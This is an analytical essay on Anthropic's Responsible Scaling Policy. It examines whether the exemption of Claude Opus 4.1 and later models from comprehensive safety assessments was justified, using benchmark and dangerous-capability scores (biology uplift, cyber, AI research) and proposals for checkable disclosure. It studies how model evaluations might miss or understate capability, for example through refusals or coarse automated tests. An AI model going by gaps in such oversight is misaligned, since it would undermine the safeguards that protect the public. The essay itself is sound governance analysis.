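Claude Opus 4.1 is the only one of the three releases for which Anthropic published its reasoning under Section 3.1. In Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the company concludes that the model didn't need a comprehensive assessment. The argument takes up about half a page and has four steps:

1. Anthropic must carry out a comprehensive assessment when a model is "notably more capable" than the last model that had one. That means it meets the compute criterion or the six-month criterion.
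2. "Claude Opus 4.1 does not meet either criterion relative to Claude Opus 4."
3. Under Section 3.1, a model below the standard needs no further testing.
4. New evaluations under the policy were "therefore not required".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published 75 days earlier, had described the rule less accurately. It repeated the line from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that the policy requires comprehensive evaluations before Anthropic releases frontier models. If that had been the rule, Opus 4.1 would have needed them too.

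The argument is nearly valid. Step 1 gives one reason for a comprehensive assessment but allows for others, so Anthropic needs step 3 to rule those out. The only remaining trigger is the discretion of the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan. Anthropic doesn't mention it, but calls its tests of the model voluntary, so Kaplan presumably didn't order an assessment. The conclusion then depends on step 2, which combines a choice of baseline with a claim about the calendar and a claim about compute.

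### The baseline and the six months

Opus 4 is a sound baseline. Anthropic tested several snapshots of it, including helpful-only ones, and describes a review process with a Capability Report, a critique by a second team, and a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Opus 4 was a better baseline for Opus 4.1 than Sonnet 4, although Anthropic assessed the two at the same time and either could count as the "last" model. The choice matters because Opus 4.1 would show a larger gain over Sonnet 4, the weaker of the two. The rule is meant to compare a new model with one whose dangers staff have already examined, and for an upgrade of Opus 4 that is Opus 4. The Sonnet 4 assessment was also less thorough, since staff ran its uplift trial on an earlier and probably weaker snapshot and skipped the most realistic cyber tests.

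The six-month claim is true on any plausible count. The release dates leave room for doubt only if the count starts from a very early snapshot of Opus 4. Anthropic trained Opus 4 on internet data up to March 2025, so staff are very unlikely to have finished the snapshots they assessed before then. Even counting from 1 March gives just over five months.

### The compute claim

Anthropic doesn't give a figure for the gain in effective compute, name the tests behind the claim, or say whether later finetuning counts. An outsider can still check whether the claim is believable.

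If only pretraining counts, Opus 4.1 was almost certainly below the threshold for full testing. Anthropic calls it an updated version of Opus 4 and expected it to behave much like the original. The price also stayed the same. This suggests that Anthropic further finetuned the same pretrained model, which would put the gain over Opus 4 at about 1x. If so, Anthropic could have settled the question without running any tests, which may be why it has no figure to publish.

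The broad reading needs benchmark scores. Willison put the scores that Anthropic published for the two models side by side on the day of the release:

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) | 39.2% | 43.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 79.6% | 80.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 75.5% | 78.0% |
| TAU-bench, airline | 59.6% | 56.0% |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, the odds of success rose by 11% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9% on GPQA Diamond. From Claude 3 Opus to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they rose by 76% and 44%, and Anthropic put that gain in effective compute below 4x. If the same relation between odds and effective compute held in 2025, the gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 was below 1.3x based on the first test and below 1.4x based on the second. The relation may well have changed, since the newer models can think at length before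 they answer, but it would have to have changed enormously for the gain to reach 4x.

The compute claim is very probably true on both readings. Willison thought the small version increase, from 4 to 4.1, accurately described the model.

### What "consistent with" can establish

Later in the addendum, Anthropic describes the results of its voluntary tests as "consistent with a model that does not cross" the threshold. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because a result that could easily occur when the gain is small may also easily occur when it is large. The result is evidence of a small gain only if it is more likely with a small gain than with a large one, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely it is.

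On Cybench, a set of public hacking challenges, Opus 4 solved 16 of 35 and Opus 4.1 solved 18. If a fourfold gain in effective compute doubles the odds of solving a challenge, as in the invented example earlier, a model with no gain would solve 16 on average and one with a fourfold gain would solve 22. If the challenges are also independent and equally hard, the chance of solving exactly 18 is about 11% with no gain and 5% with a fourfold gain, so the result favours no gain by only about two to one.

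Many such results together are much stronger evidence than one. Ten independent tests that each favoured the small gain by two to one would together favour it by about a thousand to one. Anthropic's tests overlap too much for that calculation, but a fourfold gain should have produced a clear jump on at least one of them, and none appeared. The results therefore count against a large gain, but we can't put a number on this because Anthropic hasn't published how scores on these tests rise with compute.

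It's also odd to call the tests voluntary, since they were automated tests in risk-relevant domains, the kind the compute criterion calls for. The phrase "no further testing" implies that some testing has already happened. Anthropic may have measured effective compute separately, or inferred a gain of about 1x from the lack of new pretraining. If not, it was using the tests to support the premise that made them optional. Anthropic does write that it compares the models partly to "support our argument" that the improvements are incremental.

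### Starting from ASL-3

The tests had a different aim from those on the earlier models because Opus 4 was already under ASL-3. Anthropic hadn't shown that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, but couldn't rule this out. Some outside experts who tested Opus 4 reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic said it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed them and might return it to ASL-2 if it didn't. In August, Anthropic still described ASL-3 as a precaution for both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

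For Opus 4.1, staff therefore concentrated on ruling out ASL-4. This doesn't quite fit the wording of Section 3.1, because in version 2.2 the stated purpose of routine testing is still to check that ASL-2 remains appropriate, and nobody was proposing ASL-2 for Opus 4.1. But under other parts of the policy, a follow-up assessment of a model under ASL-3 uses the same procedures as Section 3, and Anthropic may go on to train more capable models with preliminary and comprehensive assessments "as before". So applying the "notably more capable" test to an ASL-3 model is a fair extension of the text.

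The exemption is arguably safer under ASL-3 than under ASL-2. Opus 4 had no clear margin below the ASL-3 weapons threshold, so under ASL-2 even a slightly more capable successor would have been worrying. With ASL-3 safeguards in place, the relevant threshold was the next one, which concerns help to state weapons programmes, and Anthropic had judged Opus 4 to be far below it.

The addendum's terminology for AI research is confusing. Anthropic describes the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher as the "ASL-4 threat model". Version 2.2 of the policy calls this threshold AI R&D-4, but the 4 is the threshold's number and doesn't refer to ASL-4 safeguards. At this threshold, the policy requires the ASL-3 Security Standard and a written case that identifies the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Only the next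 threshold, AI R&D-5, requires at least ASL-4 security.

If Opus 4.1 had crossed AI R&D-4, it would already have had the required security, and Anthropic would only have had to add the written case. But a reader relying on the addendum would expect much stronger safeguards. Anthropic had used the same label in May, but stated next to it that ASL-3 security was required.

The addendum also states that the model is below "ASL-4 thresholds in all evaluated domains", including cyber attacks, but Anthropic acknowledges a few pages later that the policy has no formal cyber threshold at any level.

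### The voluntary tests

Anthropic ran only automated tests, and gave low priority to tests where models already scored near the maximum. The marks come from the May system card.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard subset of SWE-bench Verified | 16.6 of 42 | 18.4 of 42 | More than 50% |
| Cybench subset | 16 of 35 | 18 of 35 | None |
| Creative biology | 0.47 | 0.48 | None |
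| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | Above 0.80 points to ASL-3 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 | Above 0.80 points to ASL-3 |
| Speeding up low-level code, hard version | 72.65x | 58.47x | At most 100x |
| Improving a weaker model's play in a text game | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.9 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.993x | 2.837x | 4x |
| Writing a compiler, basic tests | 64.4% | 74.4% | 90% |
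| Writing a compiler, advanced tests | 9.4% | 6.8% | 90% |

Biology scores changed very little. On the creative biology test, which asks how to engineer harmless organisms in unusual ways, the margin of error was nine times the improvement. Opus 4.1 did slightly better on two of six computational biology tasks and on three of four sets of laboratory-skills questions.

Some of these changes are no bigger than the shifts in Opus 4's own scores. In May, Anthropic had reported 0.45 for Opus 4 on creative biology, so its score had since changed by more than the gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic had also reported that Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 Cybench challenges. Dropping a few challenges can't turn that into 16 of 35, because at least 17 of the solved ones would remain. Either Opus 4 did worse on a second run or staff changed the set-up. Anthropic was right to retest the old model alongside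 the new one, but the results also show that a gain of two challenges means little.

Opus 4.1 did worse than Opus 4 on five of the six AI research tasks, including forecasting and a simulated four-legged robot, and had mixed results on the sixth, the compiler. Opus 4's scores on these tasks exactly match those from May, so Anthropic evidently reused them. Anthropic attributes Opus 4.1's lower scores to expected fluctuations. This is plausible, since most of the scores record the best run, which depends partly on luck. But if chance can lower one score by a fifth and another by a third, it could also hide an improvement of that size.

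Refusals might also have lowered some biology scores. Opus 4.1 gave harmful answers to 1.2% of prohibited requests, down from 2.7%. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Opus 4 but doesn't mention doing so for Opus 4.1. This matters less for a voluntary test than it would for a comprehensive assessment.

### How close the model came to the software mark

Claude Opus 4.1's largest gain relative to a published threshold was on the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 42 real software problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour. The threshold is solving half of them, or 21.

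- Opus 4 solved 16.6 on average, so it was 21 − 16.6 = 4.4 problems short.
- Opus 4.1 solved 18.4, a gain of 1.8.
- The upgrade therefore covered 1.8 / 4.4, or about 41%, of the distance that Opus 4 had left.

The gain of 1.8 seems like rapid progress for an incremental release, and it is larger than Opus 4's lead of 1.2 over Sonnet 4. Another gain one and a half times as large would reach the threshold.

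But the 41% can't be converted into effective compute, because it depends on where Anthropic put the mark and how close Opus 4 already was to it. With a mark of 60%, the same gain would have covered 21% of the distance. With the original mark, it would have covered 180% if Opus 4 had already solved 20 problems. Effective compute depends on how much more training compute the baseline would need to solve another 1.8 problems, which the mark doesn't affect. Anthropic would also have to combine this result with scores from other risk-relevant tests, some of which fell.

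The mark relates to the checkpoint for software tasks of two to eight hours, which comes well before AI R&D-4. Anthropic had used two tests for this checkpoint in May, and Opus 4 had already passed the mark on the other one, a data-cleaning task. Under the policy, Anthropic should be close to ASL-3 security by the time a model reaches the checkpoint, and should publish an update and start testing for the full research thresholds. Reaching the checkpoint would have had little practical effect by August, because Anthropic already had that security and was running such tests.

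### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic lists five kinds of evidence that it gathered for Opus 4 but not for Opus 4.1. The Opus 4 results from May suggest what each could have added.

- Human uplift trials could have shown whether Opus 4.1 helped novices more. People planning how to acquire a biological weapon had scored 63% on average with Opus 4 and 25% without it, an uplift of about 2.5x. An average of 70% would have brought this to Anthropic's limit of 2.8x. With only 8 to 10 people in a group, though, a trial could easily have missed a small change, and a high figure would have pointed to ASL-3, which the model already had.
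- Expert red-teaming could have found new dangerous skills that fixed questions don't cover. In May, a specialist had spent two days on whether the models could help experts develop new biological threats, and found Opus 4 about as capable as a helpful-only version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- The second AI research suite could have cleared up a puzzle. Opus 4 had scored 0.355, below the 0.440 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and well below the mark of 0.6. Anthropic suspected that it had tuned the prompts for the older model. With better prompts, a new run could have shown whether the low score was real.
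- The internal use survey could have picked up practical improvements that benchmarks miss. Four researchers had each spent over two hours trying Opus 4 on their own work, and none thought it could replace a junior colleague.
- New tests by government partners could have provided an independent check. They matter most for chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, where Anthropic relies on its partners, so it apparently had no new evidence on these for Opus 4.1.

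The most significant omission is red-teaming by an expert in new biological threats, because staff were trying to rule out ASL-4. The addendum lists two automated biology tests as ASL-4 rule-out evaluations, creative biology and the computational biology tasks. Anthropic had said in May that it didn't treat creative biology as a strong ASL-4 rule-out, partly because models already seemed to beat human experts on it. The computational biology tasks had a small problem with answers that models could look up or remember. Without the May red-teaming to build on, the August results would have been weak evidence about ASL-4.

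Of the omissions, the survey is the hardest to excuse as too much work, since the May version took four people a few hours each. The only cyber score Anthropic published was for Cybench, although in May it had called attacks on networks of several machines a key indicator of catastrophic risk.

None of this breaks the policy. If the model was below the standard, Anthropic could have left out the automated tests as well.

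### Outside measurements and criticism

Epoch AI, an outside organisation, also found a small improvement. *Claude Opus 4.1 (27k thinking)* (2025) gives the model 141 on an index that combines more than 42 benchmarks, and *Claude Opus 4 (16k thinking)* (2025) gives its predecessor 140. The newer model was also allowed more thinking, so the one-point difference may not be due to the upgrade.

METR (2026) estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 86 minutes for Opus 4 (range 44 to 144) and 114 minutes for Opus 4.1 (range 56 to 215), an increase of about 1.3x, though the ranges are wide and overlap. On the same tasks, METR found that the best models' horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024, or about 1.6x over the 75 days between the two releases. Opus 4.1 therefore improved on Opus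 4 by less than the trend for the best models.

Anthropic's announcement included a more favorable view from Windsurf, which makes programming software. On Windsurf's own benchmark, Opus 4.1 improved on Opus 4 by roughly as much as Sonnet 4 had improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's estimates agree, since the time horizon rose by about 1.3x in both cases, from 56 minutes to 75 for the Sonnet models. This is awkward for Anthropic, because it called the gains in Opus 4.1 "incremental" but gave Sonnet 4 a new generation number and a much fuller assessment. These results don't show that Opus 4.1 should have had a fuller assessment too, since neither measurement covers biology and the policy doesn't measure gains by time horizon.

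In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, Mowshowitz also thought the practical gain in coding was larger than the benchmarks suggested. He warned that user reports on small upgrades are noisy, and that Anthropic had changed Claude's instructions in its own app at about the same time. He attributed most of the differences in the safety tests to measurement error. He would have given extremely low odds to the upgrade crossing another important threshold, and thought the model very clearly didn't need ASL-4 safeguards.

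He accepted that the rule needs some threshold, because nobody would want a hypothetical Claude 4.0.1 to need a full round of tests. But he thought the criteria "seem a little loose" now that Anthropic was applying them, and guessed that the company agreed, since it had tested the model anyway.

Stein-Perlman warned in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the six-month interval would become uncomfortable as models got closer to being dangerous. By August 2025 they were closer, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that its best model met the weapons threshold. Yet it was relying largely on tests of an earlier version. The ASL-3 safeguards address much of this concern for Opus 4.1, but they would do less for a model approaching ASL-4.

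The best defence of the exemption is that the rule exists to spare small updates from full testing, and Opus 4.1 was almost exactly that kind of update. The gain was small on almost every measure, the baseline was recent and thoroughly tested, and the stronger safeguards were already in place. Repeating the trials and expert interviews after 75 days would have taken staff and specialists away from the models with "substantially larger improvements" that Anthropic promised within weeks, where their work mattered more.

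However, that defence depends on the gain being small, and the criteria allow much larger gains. A model with 3.8 times the effective compute of Opus 4 would also have qualified for the exemption, and Anthropic could have justified it in the same words.

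## Publishing the decision so that outsiders can check it

Whether Anthropic owed the public an effective-compute figure for Opus 4.1 depends on what it had promised to publish.

### What the policy obliged Anthropic to publish

Section 7.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company to releasing "key information" about how it evaluates and deploys its models, partly "to enable examination of our actions". This information leaves out sensitive details but includes Anthropic's plans for comprehensive assessments and safeguards. When Anthropic deploys a model, it must also release summaries of the Capability Report and of any Safeguards Report, which documents the protections around the model.

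A preliminary assessment that finds no need for a comprehensive one isn't on the list. Staff write a Capability Report to document a comprehensive assessment, so an exempt model has no report to summarise. The general promise arguably covers the decision anyway, because the list only gives examples and a decision to skip the main safety assessment seems to be key information about how Anthropic evaluated a model. But Anthropic decides what counts as key. The duty to publish model cards doesn't help much either, because a card has to describe the evaluations but not why Anthropic chose them.

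The same gap exists inside the company. Anthropic promises its staff summaries of Capability Reports and asks internal teams for feedback on the reports, but it makes no such promise about preliminary assessments. An employee could anonymously report a suspected miscount of the six months, but would first have to find out how colleagues had counted them.

Anthropic also said it expected to post updates on its plans at least every 6 to 12 months. Its public log of changes and updates to the policy has no entry between 14 May 2025 and 10 February 2026. That gap is within the stated range, but Anthropic released Opus 4.1 and several later models during it, so anyone looking for the reasons behind its decisions on those models has to search the system cards.

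### The yearly compliance review

Anthropic was also supposed to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review was not meant to assess "substantive outcomes".

Much of Section 3.1 is procedural in this sense. A reviewer could check that staff made a preliminary assessment before the release, compared the model with the right baseline and wrote down a starting date for the six months. Whether the gain was really below 4x is closer to a substantive outcome, so a reviewer might check only that staff had calculated a figure. Reviewers might also not look at Section 3.1 at all. Anthropic didn't list the commitments the review would cover, and expected to revise the list over time because nobody had reviewed a policy of this kind before.

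Anthropic didn't promise to publish the results. Its log contained none as of 26 May 2026, about 19 months after version 2.0 took effect. Anthropic may have published a review elsewhere, or received one and kept it private. The only compliance findings in the log are those Anthropic made about itself in October 2024, which include the three-day lapse.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the yearly review in almost the same words and again does not require Anthropic to publish it. Even a one-page summary would be useful if it named the releases the reviewer had looked at and listed any missing records.

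### What a checkable record contains

A record that lets an outsider check the decision would fit on half a page. Most of it isn't sensitive.

| Item | What an outsider could check | What Anthropic could reasonably withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | Whether staff applied the right text | Nothing |
| Baseline and the date of its assessment | Whether staff went back to the last fully assessed model | Nothing |
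| Tests and weights, and when staff fixed them | Whether staff could have chosen the weights to suit the scores | Dangerous questions and private datasets |
| Gain in effective compute, with its uncertainty | How far the model was from 4x | Raw training compute |
| Start and end of the six-month count | Whether the count was right | Exact days, if the total is far from six months |
| Any use of discretion | Whether the officer ordered more testing than the criteria required | Nothing |
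| Who decided, and when | Whether someone with authority decided before the release | Names of junior staff |

Suppose a developer publishes such a record for a hypothetical model. The baseline's snapshot dates from 10 March, and the new model was released on 10 August, five months later. The estimated gain is 2.5x, with a 95% range from 1.25x to 5x. Anyone can confirm the five-month gap from the dates. The claim that the gain is below 4x is less certain, because the range includes 4x. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true gain is 4x or more is about 9%.

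That chance falls to about 0.03% if the estimate is 1.2x with the same relative uncertainty. Both developers could write that their model "does not meet the criterion", and readers could not tell that one of them had taken a much bigger risk of being wrong.

For the Risk Reports it introduced in 2026, Anthropic lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy among its reasons for redacting material. Public safety is a good reason to withhold questions about weapons, and intellectual property is a good reason to withhold raw training compute, which would reveal a lot about a model's cost. But readers can't work out that cost from the gain in effective compute, which is a ratio of performance. If Anthropic worried that an exact figure would show competitors how fast it was improving, it could publish a band, such as "below 2x".

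The weights are harder to publish, because they might reveal which private tests Anthropic finds most informative. Anthropic could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the list of weights before testing begins. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor who later saw the list could confirm that staff hadn't altered it, and Anthropic wouldn't have to make the list public.

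Anthropic could publish such records on its Transparency Hub, which already has a summary table for each model with key details about its capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). The testing decision would take up a few more rows in the table.

### Later decisions under the same rule

Anthropic kept the rule for more than six months after Opus 4.1. The table shows how it explained four of its later decisions.

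| Model | Reason for the level of testing | Comparison models | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Below the "notably more capable" threshold | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | The Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the decision |
| Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | A smaller class of model | Mainly Sonnet 4 | Not stated |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | "Strong performance across many evaluations" | No baseline named | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
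| Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | Not "notably more capable" than Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | The Responsible Scaling Officer |

Anthropic didn't give an effective-compute figure, the weights of the tests or a starting date for the six months in any of these explanations. It didn't mention the officer's discretion either.

For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic quoted both criteria in full, so readers could at least see what the decision was supposed to depend on. But it didn't say which of the three comparison models was the baseline. It must have been Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, because Opus 4.1 had never had a comprehensive assessment.

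The missing figures mattered more for Sonnet 4.5 than they had for Opus 4.1. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on internet data up to July 2025, four months later than the data for Opus 4. The model probably had some new pretraining, so Anthropic couldn't assume a gain of 1x even on the narrow reading of effective compute. Four months of progress at the average pace Anthropic had estimated for the field is a gain of about 3.3x.

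Anthropic also did not publish the date when staff saved the assessed snapshot of Opus 4, so outsiders cannot tell whether six months had passed when Sonnet 4.5 came out. If staff saved it in early March 2025, six months had passed by early September, but if they saved it in April, six months had not passed by the release.

Staff again ran no uplift trials or outside red-teaming for biology, but they brought back several tests they had left out for Opus 4.1, including the second AI research suite, the staff survey and attacks on simulated networks. Anthropic also wrote that its models had "arguably" reached the checkpoint for software tasks of two to eight hours. So a model could arguably have reached a checkpoint on the way to a dangerous capability and still be exempt from a comprehensive assessment, because under Section 3.1 only the distance from the baseline counts.

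In a caption in the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic also explains that Opus 4.1 had scored lower on one virology task because staff hadn't used a helpful-only version. Refusals had presumably lowered one of the scores that Anthropic offered in the Opus 4.1 addendum in August as evidence of a small gain. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers needed to know it when they first saw the score.

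Anthropic's reason for Haiku 4.5 doesn't come from Section 3.1. Anthropic wrote that because the model belonged to a smaller class, staff used automated tests to rule out the need for ASL-3. Size isn't a sufficient reason, because a small model can still be notably more capable than its baseline. Anthropic could easily have given a better one by citing the comparison with Sonnet 4. Haiku 4.5 solved 15 of 32 Cybench challenges while Sonnet 4 solved 22, and the two models did about equally well on the hard software problems.

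Haiku 4.5 was also the only one of the four that Anthropic released under ASL-2, so a mistaken exemption would have left it with the weakest safeguards. On one virology task it scored 0.76, above Sonnet 4's 0.60 and close to the 0.80 that points to ASL-3. On the other task it scored 0.17, and Anthropic judged that the results as a whole ruled out ASL-3. That judgement is plausible, and readers can examine it because Anthropic published the scores.

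By contrast, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.5 did need full testing. It wrote that the model's strong performance "warranted a comprehensive assessment", but named neither criterion in its account of the release decision. Strong performance isn't a criterion, because the rule concerns improvement over a baseline. The six-month criterion would have been a much simpler reason. The changelog of the Opus 4.5 card begins on 24 November 2025, six months and two days after the release of Opus 4, and an assessed snapshot of Opus 4 would have been even older. Opus 4.5 therefore met that criterion by almost any way of counting, whatever its gain in effective compute.

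The assessment of Opus 4.5 also shows what the exemptions could have missed. On a range of biology tasks, the model did as well as Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 or slightly better. But in an expert uplift trial, Anthropic found it "meaningfully more helpful" than earlier models. Participants scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors, though they still made errors that would have caused their protocols to fail.

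Anthropic had relied on automated tests to exempt Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and those tests apparently miss some of what makes a model useful to someone planning an attack. This one trial weakens the inference that flat automated scores mean a negligible increase in danger, though it doesn't show that either exemption was wrong. It's also a good reason to publish which tests an exemption rests on.

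### The lighter track for Sonnet 4.6

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February 2026, a week before version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic explains in the card's "Preliminary assessment process" section that staff ran only automated tests because the model wasn't notably more capable than Opus 4.6.

In the policy, the preliminary assessment is the first step for every model. But in the card, Anthropic writes that Sonnet 4.6 "warranted a preliminary assessment" because it generally scored below Opus 4.6. By this time, staff seem to have been using the term for a lighter set of tests for models they already expected to be weaker.

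Even so, this is the easiest of the exemptions to check. If the baseline outscores the new model on the relevant tests, the gain in effective compute is below 1x, and outsiders can confirm this from the published scores alone. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version and reported the highest score from any snapshot, which makes it less likely that refusals hid a capability.

The comparison is valid under Section 3.1 only if Opus 4.6 had been through a comprehensive assessment, and Anthropic doesn't confirm this where it explains the decision. If Opus 4.6 hadn't, the baseline was Opus 4.5, whose card had come out about 12 weeks earlier. The six-month criterion would probably still not have been met, but the compute criterion would be less clear. For instance, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.593 on creative biology, close to Opus 4.6's 0.603 but well above Opus 4.5's 0.524.

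The general comparison also has exceptions. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.84 on one virology task, against 0.79 for Opus 4.6, and did slightly better on the hard software problems. These differences are small, but a model that is weaker overall can be stronger in the area that matters for a particular threat.

Anthropic had made a related promise when it released Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that "clearly" exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It hoped this would let it avoid difficult decisions about whether a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, because it would write the report either way.

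Sonnet 4.6 was roughly level with Opus 4.5 on coding, but scored higher on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning (58.3% against 37.6%), and on computer use (72.5% against 66.3%). Anthropic didn't write a full report for Sonnet 4.6 because it judged that the model didn't go beyond Opus 4.6, which already had one. It added a short analysis of how the arguments about Opus 4.6 applied. This sensibly avoided duplicate work, but it depended on not counting Sonnet 4.6 as a "frontier" model and on comparing it with Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.5. Anthropic could change the comparison so easily because it had never defined "frontier" or "clearly".

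### What replaced the rule

Version 3.0 replaced the preliminary and comprehensive assessments with Risk Reports, which Anthropic committed to publishing every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must cover all of its public models and some internal ones, give the evidence about their capabilities and safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The first Risk Report under this version covers a small number of catastrophic risks and assesses the company's systems together.

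Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish an update between Risk Reports when it publicly deploys a model that it judges to be "significantly more capable" than every model in the latest report. The update, in the system card or elsewhere, must discuss how the model changes the report's analysis. The section does not define "significantly more capable", and no number has replaced the 4x.

A "notably more capable" model used to need weeks of further testing, whereas a "significantly more capable" one now needs a published discussion. Anthropic still has to include evaluation results for every model in the next Risk Report, but version 3.4 doesn't repeat the old elicitation requirements, such as testing models without safety training.

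Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, "refines" the rule on updates for individual models, according to Anthropic's changelog. The wording in version 3.4 probably dates from that change, since none of the five changes listed for version 3.4 concerns these updates. Anthropic now compares a new model with all models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed in a Risk Report, system card or other document. The relevant risks are those from chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research.

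This change makes an update less likely. In version 3.0, the comparison models stayed the same until the next Risk Report, so the gains from several upgrades would add up. Now each upgrade can join the comparison models as soon as Anthropic analyses its risks in a system card, so small gains could accumulate without triggering an update.

The regular Risk Reports limit the problem, because Anthropic has to cover every public model in the next one, however small the improvement. Since version 3.4, each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a model just after that date and publishes the next report six months after the last, about seven months could pass before a Risk Report covers the model. Under version 3.0, the maximum was about six months.

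Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version of a report, at least in general terms, as it had already done in its previous report. At the same time, Anthropic narrowed internal access to the full text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026, two days after version 3.3 took effect. Anthropic concluded that the model "does not advance the capability frontier beyond our most capable model". This claim is stronger than the policy requires, because a model that is no better than the best earlier one can't be significantly better. It's also relatively easy to check, since readers can compare the two models' scores without knowing what "significantly" means.

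The definition matters when a model outperforms the best earlier one. Outsiders also have the most reason to want a separate analysis then, but the policy gives no way to tell how large the improvement has to be.

### Whether judgement is better than a number

Employees, auditors and journalists can hold a company to a figure of 4x, but not easily to "significantly more capable". The wording is especially hard to enforce because the duty applies only if Anthropic itself "determines" that a model meets that description. If it never makes that determination, the duty doesn't apply, and an employee can't accuse the company of breaking it.

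In practice, outsiders lost less than this suggests, and an honest judgement is better than a threshold that only looks precise. Anthropic didn't publish an effective-compute figure for any of the decisions described here, so outsiders had never been able to use the number. The result under the old criterion also depended on tests and weights that Anthropic hadn't specified.

The rule that replaced the six-month criterion is better because outsiders can check it. They couldn't tell when the old count began, but they can see when Anthropic publishes each Risk Report and count the months to the next without knowing anything about snapshots or finetuning.

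The new rule may also give Anthropic less reason to avoid a "yes". GovAI reports the company's argument that the old policy created a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because crossing one triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI doesn't discuss the testing criteria, but the same argument applies to them on a smaller scale. A finding of 4x would have required weeks of work and perhaps delayed a release, whereas a finding of "significantly more capable" adds a few pages to a system card that Anthropic was going to write anyway.

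GovAI came to view the new policy fairly positively, largely because Risk Reports contain Anthropic's reasoning and cover internal models. Its main worry about transparency was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy required outside review of a Risk Report only if the report was significantly redacted and covered a "highly capable" model, which is a very high bar.

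Later versions partly address this. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers. But nobody outside Anthropic decides whether a new model is significantly more capable, and a reviewer who sees only the Risk Reports might not learn how the company made that decision between reports.

Mowshowitz is less forgiving. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, written shortly before version 3.0, he thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but that its process "is breaking down" and wasn't on track to get the answer reliably right for Opus 5. Earlier in the commentary, he accepted that a model that barely passes may still be safe enough, but objected that "thresholds exist for a reason". He also complained that Anthropic was releasing models every month or two and giving outside testers only days.

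His remark about thresholds concerned dangerous capabilities, but it also applies to the testing decision. Readers can see and object when a company sets a number in advance and then explains away a result close to it, but they can't see how close the decision was if the company relied on judgement from the start. Frequent releases make this worse, because at one model every month or two, Anthropic could make several such judgements between Risk Reports.

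Anthropic could keep the flexibility and still give outsiders something to check. Before testing a new model, it could state which earlier model is the strongest, which tests it will use to compare the two, and how large an improvement it would treat as significant. It could still depart from that threshold if the tests turned out to be misleading, provided it published the scores and its reason.
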